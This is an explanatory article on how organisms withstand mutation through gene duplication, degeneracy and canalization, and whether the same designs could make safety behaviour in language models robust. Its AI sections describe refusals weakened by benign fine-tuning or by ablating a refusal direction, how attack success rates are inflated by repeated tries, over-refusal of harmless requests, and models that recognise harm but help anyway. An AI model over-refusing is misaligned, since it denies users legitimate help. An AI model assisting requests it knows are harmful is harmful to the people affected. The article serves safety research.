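# Redundancy, degeneracy and canalization: how organisms withstand mutation, and whether AI values can be built the same way

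## Robustness in organisms and in trained models: the basic ideas

In biology, a trait is robust if it persists when something disturbs the organism. A yeast cell or a worm often grows normally after losing the use of a gene, and biologists have spent decades finding out why. Developers of AI language models now face a related problem. Safety behaviour trained into a model, such as refusing to help with a crime, can weaken when someone trains the model further, even on harmless material. Several research groups have tried designs that resemble the ways organisms withstand genetic damage.

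### Genes, mutations and traits

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for making a molecule, usually a protein. An organism's genome is all of its DNA, and a genotype is one particular version of that sequence. A mutation changes the sequence by replacing one letter with another, or by deleting or duplicating a longer piece. The phenotype is the traits that result from the genotype, at any level from the fold of a protein to the shape of a wing. Fitness is an organism's success in surviving and leaving offspring. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues, 2024) reports that most mutations have only a limited effect on fitness.

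Mutational robustness is the share of mutations that leave a trait intact. For short molecules researchers can simply count. Take a genotype *g* with phenotype *p*, written as *L* letters from an alphabet of *K*. It has (*K* − 1)*L* neighbours that differ from it by one letter. If $n_{p,g}$ of them keep the phenotype, the robustness of the genotype, as *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* defines it, is

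$$\rho_g = \frac{n_{p,g}}{(K-1)L}$$

An RNA strand of 12 letters has 36 neighbours that differ from it by one letter, because each letter can change to any of three others. If 27 of them fold into the same shape as the original strand, its robustness is 0.75. The robustness of the phenotype is the average robustness of all genotypes with that shape.

Robustness that high is possible because genotypes far outnumber phenotypes. For RNA of length $L$, *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve* gives $4^L$ sequences and roughly $1.8^L$ folded shapes, which for 20 letters means about a trillion sequences and just over a hundred thousand shapes. This surplus is not enough by itself, because if shapes were assigned to sequences at random, a mutant would keep its parent's shape only as often as that shape occurs among all sequences, which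 is rarely. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* tested this on "biomorphs", branching figures that a program by Richard Dawkins draws from a handful of numbers, and found robustness far above the random level. Some of these numbers have no effect on a given figure, so genotypes that produce the same figure tend to be neighbours.

Nobody can try every mutation in a living cell, so experimenters mutate the DNA and measure how often a trait survives. For example, *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* reports the share of cells that still glowed afterwards.

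### Robust to what?

Félix and Wagner (2008) argue in *Robustness and evolution* that "robust" is meaningful only when we specify which trait is robust and to which disturbance. They distinguish random noise inside the organism, changes in its environment, and changes in its genes. For example, human fingerprint patterns differ between identical twins, so they are not robust to noise, though they may be robust to other disturbances.

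Their main example is the vulva of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the organ through which it lays eggs. Six cells in a row can form it, and normally three do. Among genetically identical worms in standard laboratory conditions, the pattern goes wrong in about one in a thousand animals or fewer. Starving the larvae at one particular stage tends to make the organ form around the wrong cell, though it comes out nearly normal. Two genes, *gap-1* and *sli-1*, help restrain the signal that causes cells to become vulval tissue. Disabling either one has no visible effect, but disabling both in the same worm makes too many cells do so. An experimenter who tested only single mutations would therefore have called the trait robust to the loss of these genes, and would have missed how close each loss had brought it to failing.

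For this reason, Whitacre (2012), in *Biological robustness*, warns against generalizing beyond the disturbances a study has tried. Averages can also mislead. Whitacre describes a survey of the plant *Arabidopsis* in which most of 500,000 single-letter DNA differences had little effect on the plant's traits, while six regions of the genome had large effects across the whole system.

### Copies, substitutes and buffered development

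Organisms withstand mutation mainly through redundancy, degeneracy and canalization. Redundancy means having several copies of the same part, any of which can do the job. Degeneracy means having structurally different parts that do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* (Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the difference with boats. A boat with two identical engines has redundancy. If one engine breaks, the other takes over, but a tank of bad fuel stops both. A boat with sails and oars has degeneracy, so it can still be rowed when there is no wind.

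Canalization is the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite genetic or environmental variation. The biologist C. H. Waddington proposed the idea in 1942. Genetic differences that development buffers in this way can accumulate with no visible effect until the buffering fails. Biologists call these differences cryptic variation.

The categories overlap, because canalization is a result that both spare copies and unlike parts may help to produce. Félix and Wagner also use a broader term, distributed robustness, for robustness that comes from interactions among many unlike parts rather than from spare copies. Not every robust trait owes its robustness to natural selection. They suggest that some robustness may come "for free" because so many different genotypes produce the same trait.

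### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, simple units multiply each input by a stored number, called a weight, add up the products, and pass on a result. These results are called activations. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The model computes new activations for each prompt, but its weights change only during training. Training means measuring the error in the model's output, calculating how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusting all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it.

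Most developers disclose few details of this process. The Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion weights, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the stages:

- **Pretraining**, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web text, academic papers and other documents.
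- **Midtraining**, on 100 billion tokens of selected material, heavy in mathematics, code and questions with answers. A shorter stage on long documents follows.
- **Post-training**, which turns the result into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning has the model imitate example answers. Preference training, here by a method with the name DPO, uses pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well on some check.

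For the 32-billion-weight model, everything before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. "Midtraining" is the least settled of the three terms. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition, and uses it for any intermediate phase smaller than pretraining and larger than post-training.

Models normally acquire safety behaviour in post-training, and a modest amount of data can produce much of it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists CoCoNot, a safety set, among Olmo 3's training sets. It supplies 10,957 of some 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, or about half of one percent. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 models harmful requests from SORRY-Bench at each stage of training. The pretrained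 model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, which fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised the rate again, and the finished assistant's rate was 3.9%.

The judge in this test counted only substantive help as unsafe, so the 61% of responses outside the 39% may include some where the pretrained model wandered off the question rather than refusing. Still, not every kind of post-training produces the drop. Latif and colleagues also tested versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the unsafe rates of these versions ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%, depending on what the reinforcement learning was for.

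### Matching organisms to models

The comparison pairs the genome with the weights, and a mutation with a change to the weights. Every pairing is loose somewhere.

| In an organism | In a language model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Weights | Training writes the weights; development does not write the genome |
| Mutation | Change to the weights | Mutation is random with respect to its effects; further training pushes in a chosen direction |
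| Knocking out a gene | Ablation: switching off a neuron or a pattern of activations | Genes have fairly clear boundaries; the working parts of a network often do not |
| Development | Training | Training can resume at any time and overwrite its earlier results |
| Environment | The prompt and settings at the time of use | An attacker can search for the most damaging prompt |
| Phenotype | Behaviour | Researchers see only the behaviour that their prompts bring out |

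The top row is the hardest to apply because training has two roles in the comparison. It resembles development when a developer builds a model, but it resembles mutation when somebody later retrains the finished model and its refusals fade. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes working systems of both kinds. In one, the genome is a string of text, and every generation trains its weights afresh from that string. In the other, the genome is the weights themselves, and the phenotype is the text that the network produces. Each weight has a one in ten thousand chance of changing randomly when the model copies itself. The better reading depends on the question. Treating the weights as the genome suits questions about damage to a finished model, while the data and training recipe are a closer match to a genome for questions about when in training to add safety material.

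*From genotypes to organisms* (2020), a review of how genes map onto traits, distinguishes between a genotype's generative properties (how an organism uses it to build the phenotype) and its variational properties (how changes in the genotype change the phenotype). Cells and neural networks have little in common in their generative properties, but the variational question for both is whether a trait persists when some entries in a very long list are changed.

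One can therefore ask "robust to what?" of a model as well. The disturbance might be a cleverly worded prompt, benign fine-tuning (further training on harmless data such as mathematics problems), or the ablation of a refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations whose strength causes it to refuse. It might also be a change of setting. When Latif and colleagues switched on the option to reason before answering in one small model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights, unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. The same weights produced different behavior under a different setting, much as one genotype can produce different phenotypes in different environments.

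### Refusal as a stand-in for values

The trait that most of these experiments follow is refusal of harmful requests. It is convenient, since a judge can usually tell from a single reply whether the model refused. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given test, so that lower is safer. In the notation of Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, slightly adapted, it is

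$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(M(\tau(P_i)),\,P_i\big)$$

where $P_i$ is a harmful request, τ is whatever the attacker does to it (adding a phrase, say, or nothing at all), *M* is the model, and *J* is a judge that returns 1 if the reply counts as a success for the attacker and 0 if not. The judge may be a person, a word-matching rule or another model.

Two such rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing, and Chouldechova and colleagues show that in published comparisons they often don't. For example, two rates may differ only because one allows more tries. If a model gives in to a request 5% of the time, an attacker who tries fifty times and keeps the best result will succeed about 92% of the time against the same model.

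A low rate is also easy to achieve, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. The opposite failure is over-refusal, where a model rejects harmless requests that look like harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to training data that pairs harmful questions with refusals. The model learns to associate innocent wording in those questions with refusal, and then refuses wherever that wording appears. Tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes, count these errors. Evidence that a design has made refusal more robust must therefore include the over-refusal rate as well.

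Even with both, refusal is only a proxy for values. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) checked separately whether AI assistants refused a request and whether they understood the harm in it. Asked about secretly recording someone, a Gemini model identified the harm but still suggested hiding places for the camera. A Baichuan model refused, then judged the same request harmless when questioned about it. Understanding matters, since the models overall refused 50.2% of the requests whose harm they understood and 24.4% of the rest, but they still answered about half of the requests they recognized as harmful.

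*VALUEFLOW* (2026) found a similar gap by another method, using prompts to push models away from particular values. The prompts barely moved Claude-4 or Phi-4 on benevolence and on concern for all people, but Claude-4 refused far more often. Judged by refusals alone, the two models would have looked very different.

Refusal measures even less for AI agents, which act as well as talk. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) points out that refusing is all or nothing, while a safe action is one that does what the user wanted, stays within the authority the user gave, and is free of outside manipulation. An agent asked to clear disk space should delete some files and keep others. Refusing would prevent any damage, but it would not show whether the agent can tell which files to keep.

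## Gene duplication: backup copies and how they are lost

When a cell copies its DNA, it sometimes copies a stretch twice, which may add a single gene. A cell that copies all its DNA and then fails to divide ends up with a second copy of every gene. Two genes that descend from such a duplication are called paralogs, and a gene with no recognizable relative in the same genome is called a singleton. Paralogs are identical at first, so if a mutation destroys one, the other still makes the protein, and the organism may grow as before.

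Hsiao and Vitkup (2008), in *Role of Duplicate Genes in Robustness against Deleterious Human Mutations*, distinguish two ways a duplicate can mask the loss of a gene. In active compensation, the surviving copy takes over work that the lost copy used to do. In passive compensation, the lost copy had less to do because the other copy already did part of the job. In both cases, an experimenter who deletes the gene sees very little effect.

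### Deleting yeast genes one at a time

Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes, and researchers have built a collection of strains that each lack a different one. In 2003, Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues used growth data from this collection to compare 1,147 duplicate genes with 1,275 singletons, which have no duplicate. They compared each strain's growth with the average of all strains on five kinds of food, and counted a deletion as having weak or no effect if growth stayed above 95% of the average on all five. *Evolution of Genetic Robustness* (2023), by co-author Xun Gu, reproduces the analysis.

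Deleting a singleton killed the yeast in 29.0% of cases, compared with 12.4% for a gene with a paralog. Deletion had weak or no effect for 39.5% of singletons and 64.3% of genes with a paralog. The more the protein sequences of two paralogs had diverged, the less often deleting one was harmless, though about 53% of deletions were harmless even among the most diverged pairs. In 72 of the 98 pairs whose members differed in effect, deleting the gene that the cell used more heavily did more harm.

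To estimate how much robustness comes from spare copies, the team subtracted 39.5% from 64.3% and attributed the difference, 24.8 percentage points, to duplication. Spare copies would then account for about 284 of the some 1,240 harmless deletions in the sample, or 23%. The team put the share at a quarter and called this a lower bound. Some deletions may look harmless only because the gene wasn't needed on any of the five foods, and some apparent singletons may have a distant relative that the search missed.

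The subtraction also assumes that duplicates and singletons were equally important to begin with. Hsiao and Vitkup cite work by He and colleagues in which important yeast genes duplicated less often than others. If so, part of the 24.8-point difference reflects which genes duplicated rather than backup.

Deleting both copies avoids this difficulty. If each gene is a backup for the other, losing both should do more damage than the two separate losses would predict. Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010), in *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast*, looked for this extra damage in 494 pairs. They found it in 39.5% of the pairs from an ancient duplication of the whole yeast genome and in 18.4% of the pairs from smaller duplications. The figure for randomly paired genes was about 7%. Some paralogs therefore do back each other up, but most surviving pairs show no sign of it.

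Almost 40% of the singletons were dispensable even though they had no recognizable copy to replace them. Part of that probably comes from distributed robustness, for example through alternative chemical pathways.

### Mice and humans

Mice at first seemed to be an exception. Researchers call a mouse gene essential if animals without it die early or cannot reproduce. Su, Wang and Gu (2014), in *Effect of Duplicate Genes on Mouse Genetic Robustness*, compared 464 singletons with 2,479 duplicates from a database of mouse knockouts and found no detectable difference in how often they were essential (44.8% of singletons and 46.3% of duplicates).

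Two groups had reported the same result in 2007 but explained it differently. Liao and Zhang argued that duplicates contribute almost nothing to robustness in mice. Liang and Li found that the proteins of duplicated mouse genes interact with more partners than those of singletons, and proposed that duplicated genes are more important to begin with, which cancels out the benefit of a backup.

Su and colleagues suspected the sample. Laboratories knock out genes in the hope of seeing an effect, so they have reason to avoid genes with a fresh copy. Duplicates less than 100 million years old make up 19.6% of those in the mouse genome, but only 1.4% of those in the knockout data. To see why age should matter, suppose that a paralog's ability to replace its twin disappears at a constant rate λ. After time *t* the chance that it still can is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the rest of the cell's network covers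 for a missing gene with probability *g*, then the gene is essential only when both protections fail:

$$P_E = (1-g)(1-e^{-\lambda t})$$

Under this model, a new duplicate is almost never essential, and a very old one is essential as often as a singleton. In the mouse data, older duplicates are also more often essential. About 23% of duplicates that arose during the mammalian radiation or later were essential, compared with about 39% of all those that arose after the ancestors of land animals and bony fish separated. These figures are rough because the youngest groups are small.

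Sampling explains only part of the puzzle. Among duplicates more than 700 million years old, 54% were essential, which is higher than the rate for singletons, the maximum the model allows. Liang and Li's idea that important genes duplicate more often would explain this. When Su and colleagues corrected for age across the whole genome, they predicted that 41.7% of duplicates are essential, which is not significantly below the 44.8% for singletons. Makino, Hokamp and McLysaght (2009), in *The complex relationship of gene duplication and essentiality*, also found that in multicellular animals the comparison depends on the kind of gene and is complicated by genes that direct development.

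Researchers can't knock out genes in people, but they can study disease mutations instead. Hsiao and Vitkup found that human genes with a paralog at least 90% identical in sequence were about a third as likely to carry known disease mutations as genes with only remote paralogs. In one of their examples, mutations in the gene for the red-sensitive pigment cause partial colour-blindness, but the closely related green-sensitive pigment still works, and life expectancy hardly changes.

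Other studies of disease found the opposite. Dandage and Landry (2019), in *Paralog dependency indirectly affects the robustness of human cells*, describe work by Chen and colleagues, who found that disease genes are more common among paralogs, especially similar ones. Chen and colleagues propose that a backup weakens natural selection against harmful mutations, which then stay in the population and cause disease when the backup falls short. Dandage and Landry themselves analyzed 455 human cell lines in which researchers had disabled genes one by one. In every line, losing a gene with a paralog slowed growth less, on average, than losing a singleton. This answers the question for cells growing in a dish, but a whole body depends on genes in many ways that those cells do not.

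### Testing Ohno's hypothesis in bacteria

All of these comparisons look at gene copies long after duplication. In 1970 the geneticist Susumu Ohno predicted that, at first, one copy would do the original job while the other was free to accumulate mutations that selection would otherwise remove. He thought this spare copy might eventually acquire a new function. But far more mutations break a gene than improve it, so the spare is likely to stop working before it becomes useful. Biologists call this problem Ohno's dilemma.

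*A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* describes an experiment that tried to follow this process from the start. The researchers gave *E. coli* bacteria a gene for a protein that glows both blue and green. Some bacteria carried two working copies on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. The others carried the same plasmid, except that three changes had disabled one copy, so the two groups had equally long DNA and differed only in the number of working genes. The two copies faced in opposite directions, which stopped the cell from adding or deleting copies. Each copy had its own chemical switch, so the researchers could turn on one at a time and see whether it still worked.

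Each generation began with artificial mutation that changed about two amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, per gene. A machine then sorted the cells by their glow and kept the best 60% in the first generation, the best 1% in the second, and the best 0.01% in the remaining three. The researchers selected for green, blue, both, green without blue, or blue without green, or applied no selection. They ran each of these six regimes three times with each of the two kinds of plasmid, for a total of 36 experiments of five generations each.

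In the populations selected for green, the first round of mutation stopped 73.7% of single-copy variants and 59% of double-copy variants from glowing. The 59% is close to the 55% (0.74²) expected if each copy fails independently with probability 0.74. The second copy also helped in the second generation, when 36% of double-copy variants still glowed after mutation, compared with 18.4% of single-copy variants.

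From the third generation on, the advantage was gone. The researchers sampled about 300 variants per generation from the double-copy populations and switched on each copy separately. Only one copy still worked in 38% of cells after the first generation and in 81% after the fourth.

Both kinds of population nevertheless became more robust to mutation in later generations, probably because a mutation that helps more of the protein fold properly spread through all of them. Robustness did not rise in the populations that the researchers left unselected. In the long run, then, a sturdier protein did more to protect these bacteria against mutation than a second copy of the gene.

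The experiment gave less support to Ohno's prediction about new functions than to his prediction about robustness. Double-copy populations accumulated more mutations per gene early on (0.83 against 0.46 in the first generation), and one useful combination of mutations became common a generation sooner. But they did not evolve a brighter green faster after the researchers corrected for the initial advantage of having two genes. The researchers also selected for blue and green together, expecting one copy to specialize in each colour, but found no sign of this.

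The copies decayed quickly in large part because of the experiment's design. The first round of artificial mutation alone disabled about three in four gene copies, far more damage than genes suffer in a natural generation. Natural duplicates can also recombine, which may quickly multiply the copies and keep some working for longer (Tomanek 2024, *Shining a light on Ohno's dilemma*). The experiment therefore shows that protection comes first and decay follows, but it provides little evidence of how long the protection lasts in the wild.

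### Why more copies soon stop helping

The calculation for two copies extends to any number. If each of *k* copies fails independently with probability *q*, all of them fail with probability $q^k$. When *q* is 0.1, two copies both fail one time in a hundred, and ten copies all fail one time in ten billion.

Few real backups are that independent. Heat that unfolds a protein will also unfold the product of an identical gene, and a mutation in a regulator that switches on both copies can silence both. Let *b* be the share of failures that hit every copy at once. The chance of a shared failure is *bq*, and the chance that a given copy fails for a reason of its own is (1 − *b*)*q*. The trait disappears if there is a shared failure or if every copy fails separately, so

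$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx bq + \big((1-b)q\big)^k$$

This leaves out the small overlap between the two possibilities, so it works only when *q* is small. It would not suit the heavily mutated bacteria above. With *q* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.1, it gives:

| Copies | All failures independent | One failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.010 |

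A second copy cuts the risk to less than a fifth of what it is with one. Copies beyond the third add little, because the risk cannot fall below *bq*, here 0.01. Going from three copies to ten lowers the risk by about 7%, while halving *b* with three copies lowers it by almost half. The same arithmetic applies to a language model with several refusal mechanisms. Their number matters less than whether a single disturbance can disable them all.

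Single-gene deletions provide no information about *b*, because the experimenter removes one chosen gene and leaves its duplicate intact, which is the most favourable case for a backup.

### Copies that depend on each other

Sometimes losing one copy disables the other. In *Gene duplication can impart fragility, not robustness*, Diss, Gagnon-Arsenault and colleagues measured which partners yeast proteins bind to in normal cells and in cells lacking their paralogs. The remaining protein made up for the lost interactions in 22 of 56 pairs, but lost interactions of its own in about as many.

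A pair like this can fail more often than a single gene. If the cell needs both copies, the function is lost when either one fails, which happens with probability $1-(1-q)^2$. For *q* = 0.1 that is 0.19, against 0.1 for a single gene and 0.01 for two independent copies. The copies in real pairs seldom depend on each other so completely, but the calculation shows how duplication can add fragility.

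The dependence probably began with proteins that bind to themselves. Many proteins work as pairs of identical molecules. When the gene for such a protein duplicates, the two products can bind each other, and over time each may come to depend on the other for stability. Consistent with this, Dandage and Landry found that paralogs were about eight times more likely to bind each other if each also bound to itself. In their cell lines, losing a paralog that binds its duplicate did more harm than losing one that does not. But much of that difference arises because cells make more of the binding proteins and because these proteins have more partners in general. Dandage and Landry conclude that physical dependence may contribute but is not the main cause.

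In *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss*, Venkatesh, Quinn and colleagues (2025) first studied human cells missing a single gene. In 14 of 46 paralog pairs, the cell made more of the remaining paralog's protein after the loss, and in 3 it had less. The researchers had picked genes they expected to compensate, so they ran a larger test on tumours, whose cells often lose genes and keep growing. In 930 tumour samples, they tested 5,128 combinations of a lost gene and a paralog. The paralog's protein was more abundant in 603 combinations (12%) and less abundant in 532 (10%).

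In most cases the tumours had lost only one of a gene's two chromosomal copies, so these are responses to a partial loss. They are also correlations, though four of the compensating pairs also appeared in the single-gene experiments. The other 78% of combinations showed no clear change, but backup is still possible there, because a paralog may already be abundant enough to do the extra work.

Compensation was more common among proteins with many partners and in complexes that cells need to survive. Compensating pairs were also about two and a half times more likely than others to be "synthetic lethal", meaning that a cell survives the loss of either gene but not of both. A cell that has lost one gene of such a pair therefore looks healthy but has no backup left. For example, tumours that have lost the gene *PDS5B* contain more of the protein from its paralog *PDS5A*, and cell lines without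 *PDS5B* depend more heavily on *PDS5A*. Cancer researchers hope to target this dependence with drugs.

### Why unused backups decay, and why some survive

If one copy of a gene is enough, a yeast cell with one good copy grows as well as a neighbour with two. The extra copy helps only the rare descendants in which a mutation destroys the other, so natural selection barely favours keeping it. Dandage and Landry cite theoretical work by van Nimwegen and colleagues, which found that this advantage is too weak to preserve a duplicate unless the mutation rate or the population is exceptionally large. Meanwhile, mutations keep occurring, and most of those that have any effect are harmful.

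The ancestor of yeast duplicated all of its genes roughly 100 million years ago, and *Preservation of genetic and regulatory robustness in ancient gene duplicates* (2014) reports that 92% of those duplicates have since returned to single copies. Li and colleagues studied pairs from smaller duplications, estimating their age from mutations that do not alter the protein. They found that older pairs backed each other up less well, with a correlation of 0.85. Only ten pairs were both young enough to date and still able to compensate, so the rate of decline is uncertain.

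Li and colleagues also found 32 gene pairs that were too old for this clock and still backed each other up. Chance would have eroded the overlap long ago, so selection must have kept it. As a possible explanation, Gu suggests that losing a "spare" might reduce the organism's fitness by 1%. Most laboratory tests would miss so small an effect, but in a population of more than a few hundred, selection would still usually remove the mutants. On this view, many genes that look like unused backups are in slight but constant use.

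*Preservation of genetic and regulatory robustness in ancient gene duplicates* tested whether surviving duplicates still protect the cell. The researchers disabled a DNA repair gene in yeast and grew five lines for about 2,200 generations, restarting each from one randomly chosen colony every two or three days. Choosing colonies at random lets harmful mutations persist that competition would have removed. Protein-altering mutations appeared in 7.14% of duplicates and 5.50% of singletons, so duplicates tolerated somewhat more damage. The excess was clear only for duplicates from small-scale duplications, whereas Li and colleagues had found backup to be more common among those from the whole-genome duplication. The rankings may disagree because tolerating a small change is a different test from surviving a complete deletion.

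*Single-cell imaging of protein dynamics of paralogs reveals sources of gene retention* lists the main ways duplicate genes persist. One is dosage, where the cell benefits from the extra protein that two genes make, so losing either one harms it immediately. The copies may also divide the original gene's jobs between them, or one may acquire a new job. In each case selection favors keeping both genes, but a copy that the cell already needs is no longer entirely spare. A backup route in a neural network is likewise at risk of being lost if training never relies on it, and switching off the main route during part of training is one possible remedy.

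Partial divergence can preserve a backup as a side effect. *Moderate prevalence and evolutionary causes of paralogous compensation in humans* describes models in which the function that two paralogs share is tied to functions that only one of them has. A mutation that destroyed the shared function would also damage the unshared ones, so selection to maintain the unshared functions preserves the overlap indefinitely. The red and green pigments of the human eye are somewhat like this. Each responds to its own range of light, so selection favors keeping both, and they remain similar enough that a person who loses one can still see.

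## Degeneracy: different parts that can do the same job

Yeast often survives losing a gene that has no spare copy. Part of the reason may be degeneracy, which Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally surveyed across biology in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001). They define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. The word doesn't imply decline in this sense. Biologists also call the genetic code degenerate, because several three-letter stretches of DNA can specify the same amino acid.

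Edelman and Gally pointed out that engineers seldom rely on degeneracy. An engineer normally gives each part one job, removes side effects and adds duplicates where a failure would be serious. Evolved parts tend to do several jobs each, some of which other parts can also do.

### Same job, different weaknesses

Cells can break down glucose by two routes. Glycolysis mainly releases energy, while the pentose phosphate pathway also supplies ingredients for DNA and fats. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, reports that each can substitute for the other, although their overall effects differ. Yeast has a family of genes for adhesins, proteins that make cells stick to things. Each adhesin normally has its own role in development, but they can substitute for each other when the cell makes more or less of them than usual.

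Another example is the worm genes *gap-1* and *sli-1*, which are not copies of each other but both restrain the signal for making a vulva, so each can compensate for the loss of the other. The *sli-1* protein acts on the receptor that picks up the signal, and the *gap-1* protein acts on a molecule later in the signaling pathway.

Different parts that do the same job can look interchangeable until something disturbs them. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) describes experiments by Powell and colleagues on the neurons that drive the chewing rhythm in a crab's stomach. An experimenter can start the rhythm by stimulating a particular neuron or by applying a peptide, a small protein-like molecule. The two resulting rhythms are similar but depend on different neurons and mechanisms. A hormone affects them differently, even though it acts on the same electrical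 current in the same neuron in both cases. A signal from a sense organ affects both rhythms in much the same way, so an experimenter who tested only that signal would have taken the two circuits for copies. Having different parts therefore protects against some disturbances but not others.

For this reason, Paclet and Duprat argue that counting solutions is not enough to show degeneracy. In 2004, Prinz and colleagues simulated about twenty million versions of another crab circuit, and about 2% produced a realistic rhythm, with connection strengths that varied a hundredfold. But they ran each version under only one condition, so nobody could tell whether the successful versions would all fail under the same conditions.

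Whether two parts count as degenerate also depends on the job being considered. In a simulated spinal cord and elbow by Cattaert and colleagues (2026), the arm could still move smoothly without feedback from the tendons, because feedback from sensors in the muscles was enough. But it lost the three-burst pattern of muscle activity typical of fast movements.

Two unlike parts that do the same job can be more reliable than two identical ones. Suppose heat and a poison each strike independently with probability 0.1. Heat disables every type-A part, and the poison disables every type-B part. A pair of type-A parts fails whenever there is heat, so its chance of failure is 0.1, the same as for a single part. A pair with one part of each type fails only if both heat and the poison strike, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

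The unlike pair is more likely to lose at least one part, with a probability of 0.19 compared with 0.1 for the identical pair. Its advantage also depends on the two parts sharing no weakness. If another disturbance disables both types with probability 0.02, the unlike pair's chance of failure rises to about 0.03, and most of that comes from the shared weakness, as it did with duplicate genes.

### Measuring redundancy and degeneracy

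In *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999), Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed a way to put numbers on the distinction. Their measures use entropy, written *H*, which is the uncertainty about something in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between a group of parts *A* and an output *O* is

$$MI(A;O)=H(A)+H(O)-H(A,O)$$

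where *H*(*A*, *O*) is the entropy of the two taken together. It is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. By itself it does not show which of them causes the other to vary. Tononi and colleagues therefore inject random noise into the chosen parts and measure how much information these parts then share with the output. A superscript *P*, for perturbation, marks quantities measured this way.

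Let *X* be a system of *n* parts, and let $X_j^k$ be the *j*-th group of *k* parts that one can choose from it. Redundancy is the information that the parts carry when taken one at a time, minus the information that the whole system carries:

$$R(X;O)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}MI^P(X_j^1;O)-MI^P(X;O)$$

Degeneracy compares groups of every size with their proportional share of the total:

$$D_N(X;O)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\langle MI^P(X_j^k;O)\rangle-\frac{k}{n}MI^P(X;O)\right]$$

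The angle brackets stand for an average over all groups of size *k*. If half the parts carry, on average, more than half the information about the output, the difference counts towards degeneracy.

In a simple example, four parts each control two lamps. If two parts share a lamp, either can change it, like a hallway light with a switch at each end. Setting a part's switches at random makes each of its lamps random, which gives one bit of information per lamp. The information for any group of parts, in bits, is therefore the number of lamps the group can change.

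Now arrange four lamps in a ring, so that the parts control lamps 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. One part reaches two lamps. A pair reaches three lamps if the parts are neighbours and four if they are opposite, which averages 3.33. Any three parts reach all four lamps. The proportional shares would be 1, 2 and 3 lamps, so degeneracy is (2 − 1) + (3.33 − 2) + (4 − 3) = 3.33. Redundancy is 4 × 2 − 4 = 4. Other arrangements give:

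| Arrangement of four parts | Lamps in total | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part has its own two lamps | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All four parts control the same two lamps | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Two pairs of copies, each pair with its own two lamps | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Ring, each part sharing one lamp with each neighbour | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |

In this example, four exact copies score 3, not far below the ring, although Paclet and Duprat describe a fully redundant system as having low degeneracy. In general, *n* copies that carry *M* bits score *M*(*n* − 1)/2. The gap between the ring and the copies widens in larger systems. With ten parts, the ring scores 18.3 and the copies score 9.

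Worse, the ring and the two pairs of copies get identical scores, because each lamp has two controllers in both arrangements and averaging over all groups hides which parts share which lamps. In *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) make the related criticism that the redundancy measure gives a single number without identifying the redundant parts. A redundancy score of zero can also mislead, because synergy, the information that appears only when several parts are considered together, can cancel real overlap in the formula, as Paclet and Duprat note.

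Calculating the scores for a real network is harder still. A network of 100 parts has more than $10^{30}$ possible groups. In *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022) conclude that the standard calculation is not feasible even for networks of moderate size. They tried it on random networks of ten simulated genes, each either on or off. Cutting connections raised the degeneracy score, because the calculation did not distinguish a gene stuck in one state from a gene with a well-buffered output. Cutting lowered the score, as one would expect, only after they let every gene occasionally flip at random. Some individual networks also produced negative values, which have no clear biological meaning.

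Albert and colleagues use an alternative that needs less computation. They delete connections from a network's wiring diagram as long as every route of influence still has an equivalent, and measure redundancy as the share of connections they can delete. This works for networks of several thousand parts, but it ignores how strongly the parts act on each other.

### Wagner's case for distributed robustness

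Andreas Wagner concluded in *Distributed robustness versus redundancy as causes of mutational robustness* (2005) that distributed robustness is at least as important as spare gene copies across a whole genome, and perhaps more important. His evidence came from large gene-deletion studies and genetic variation in natural populations.

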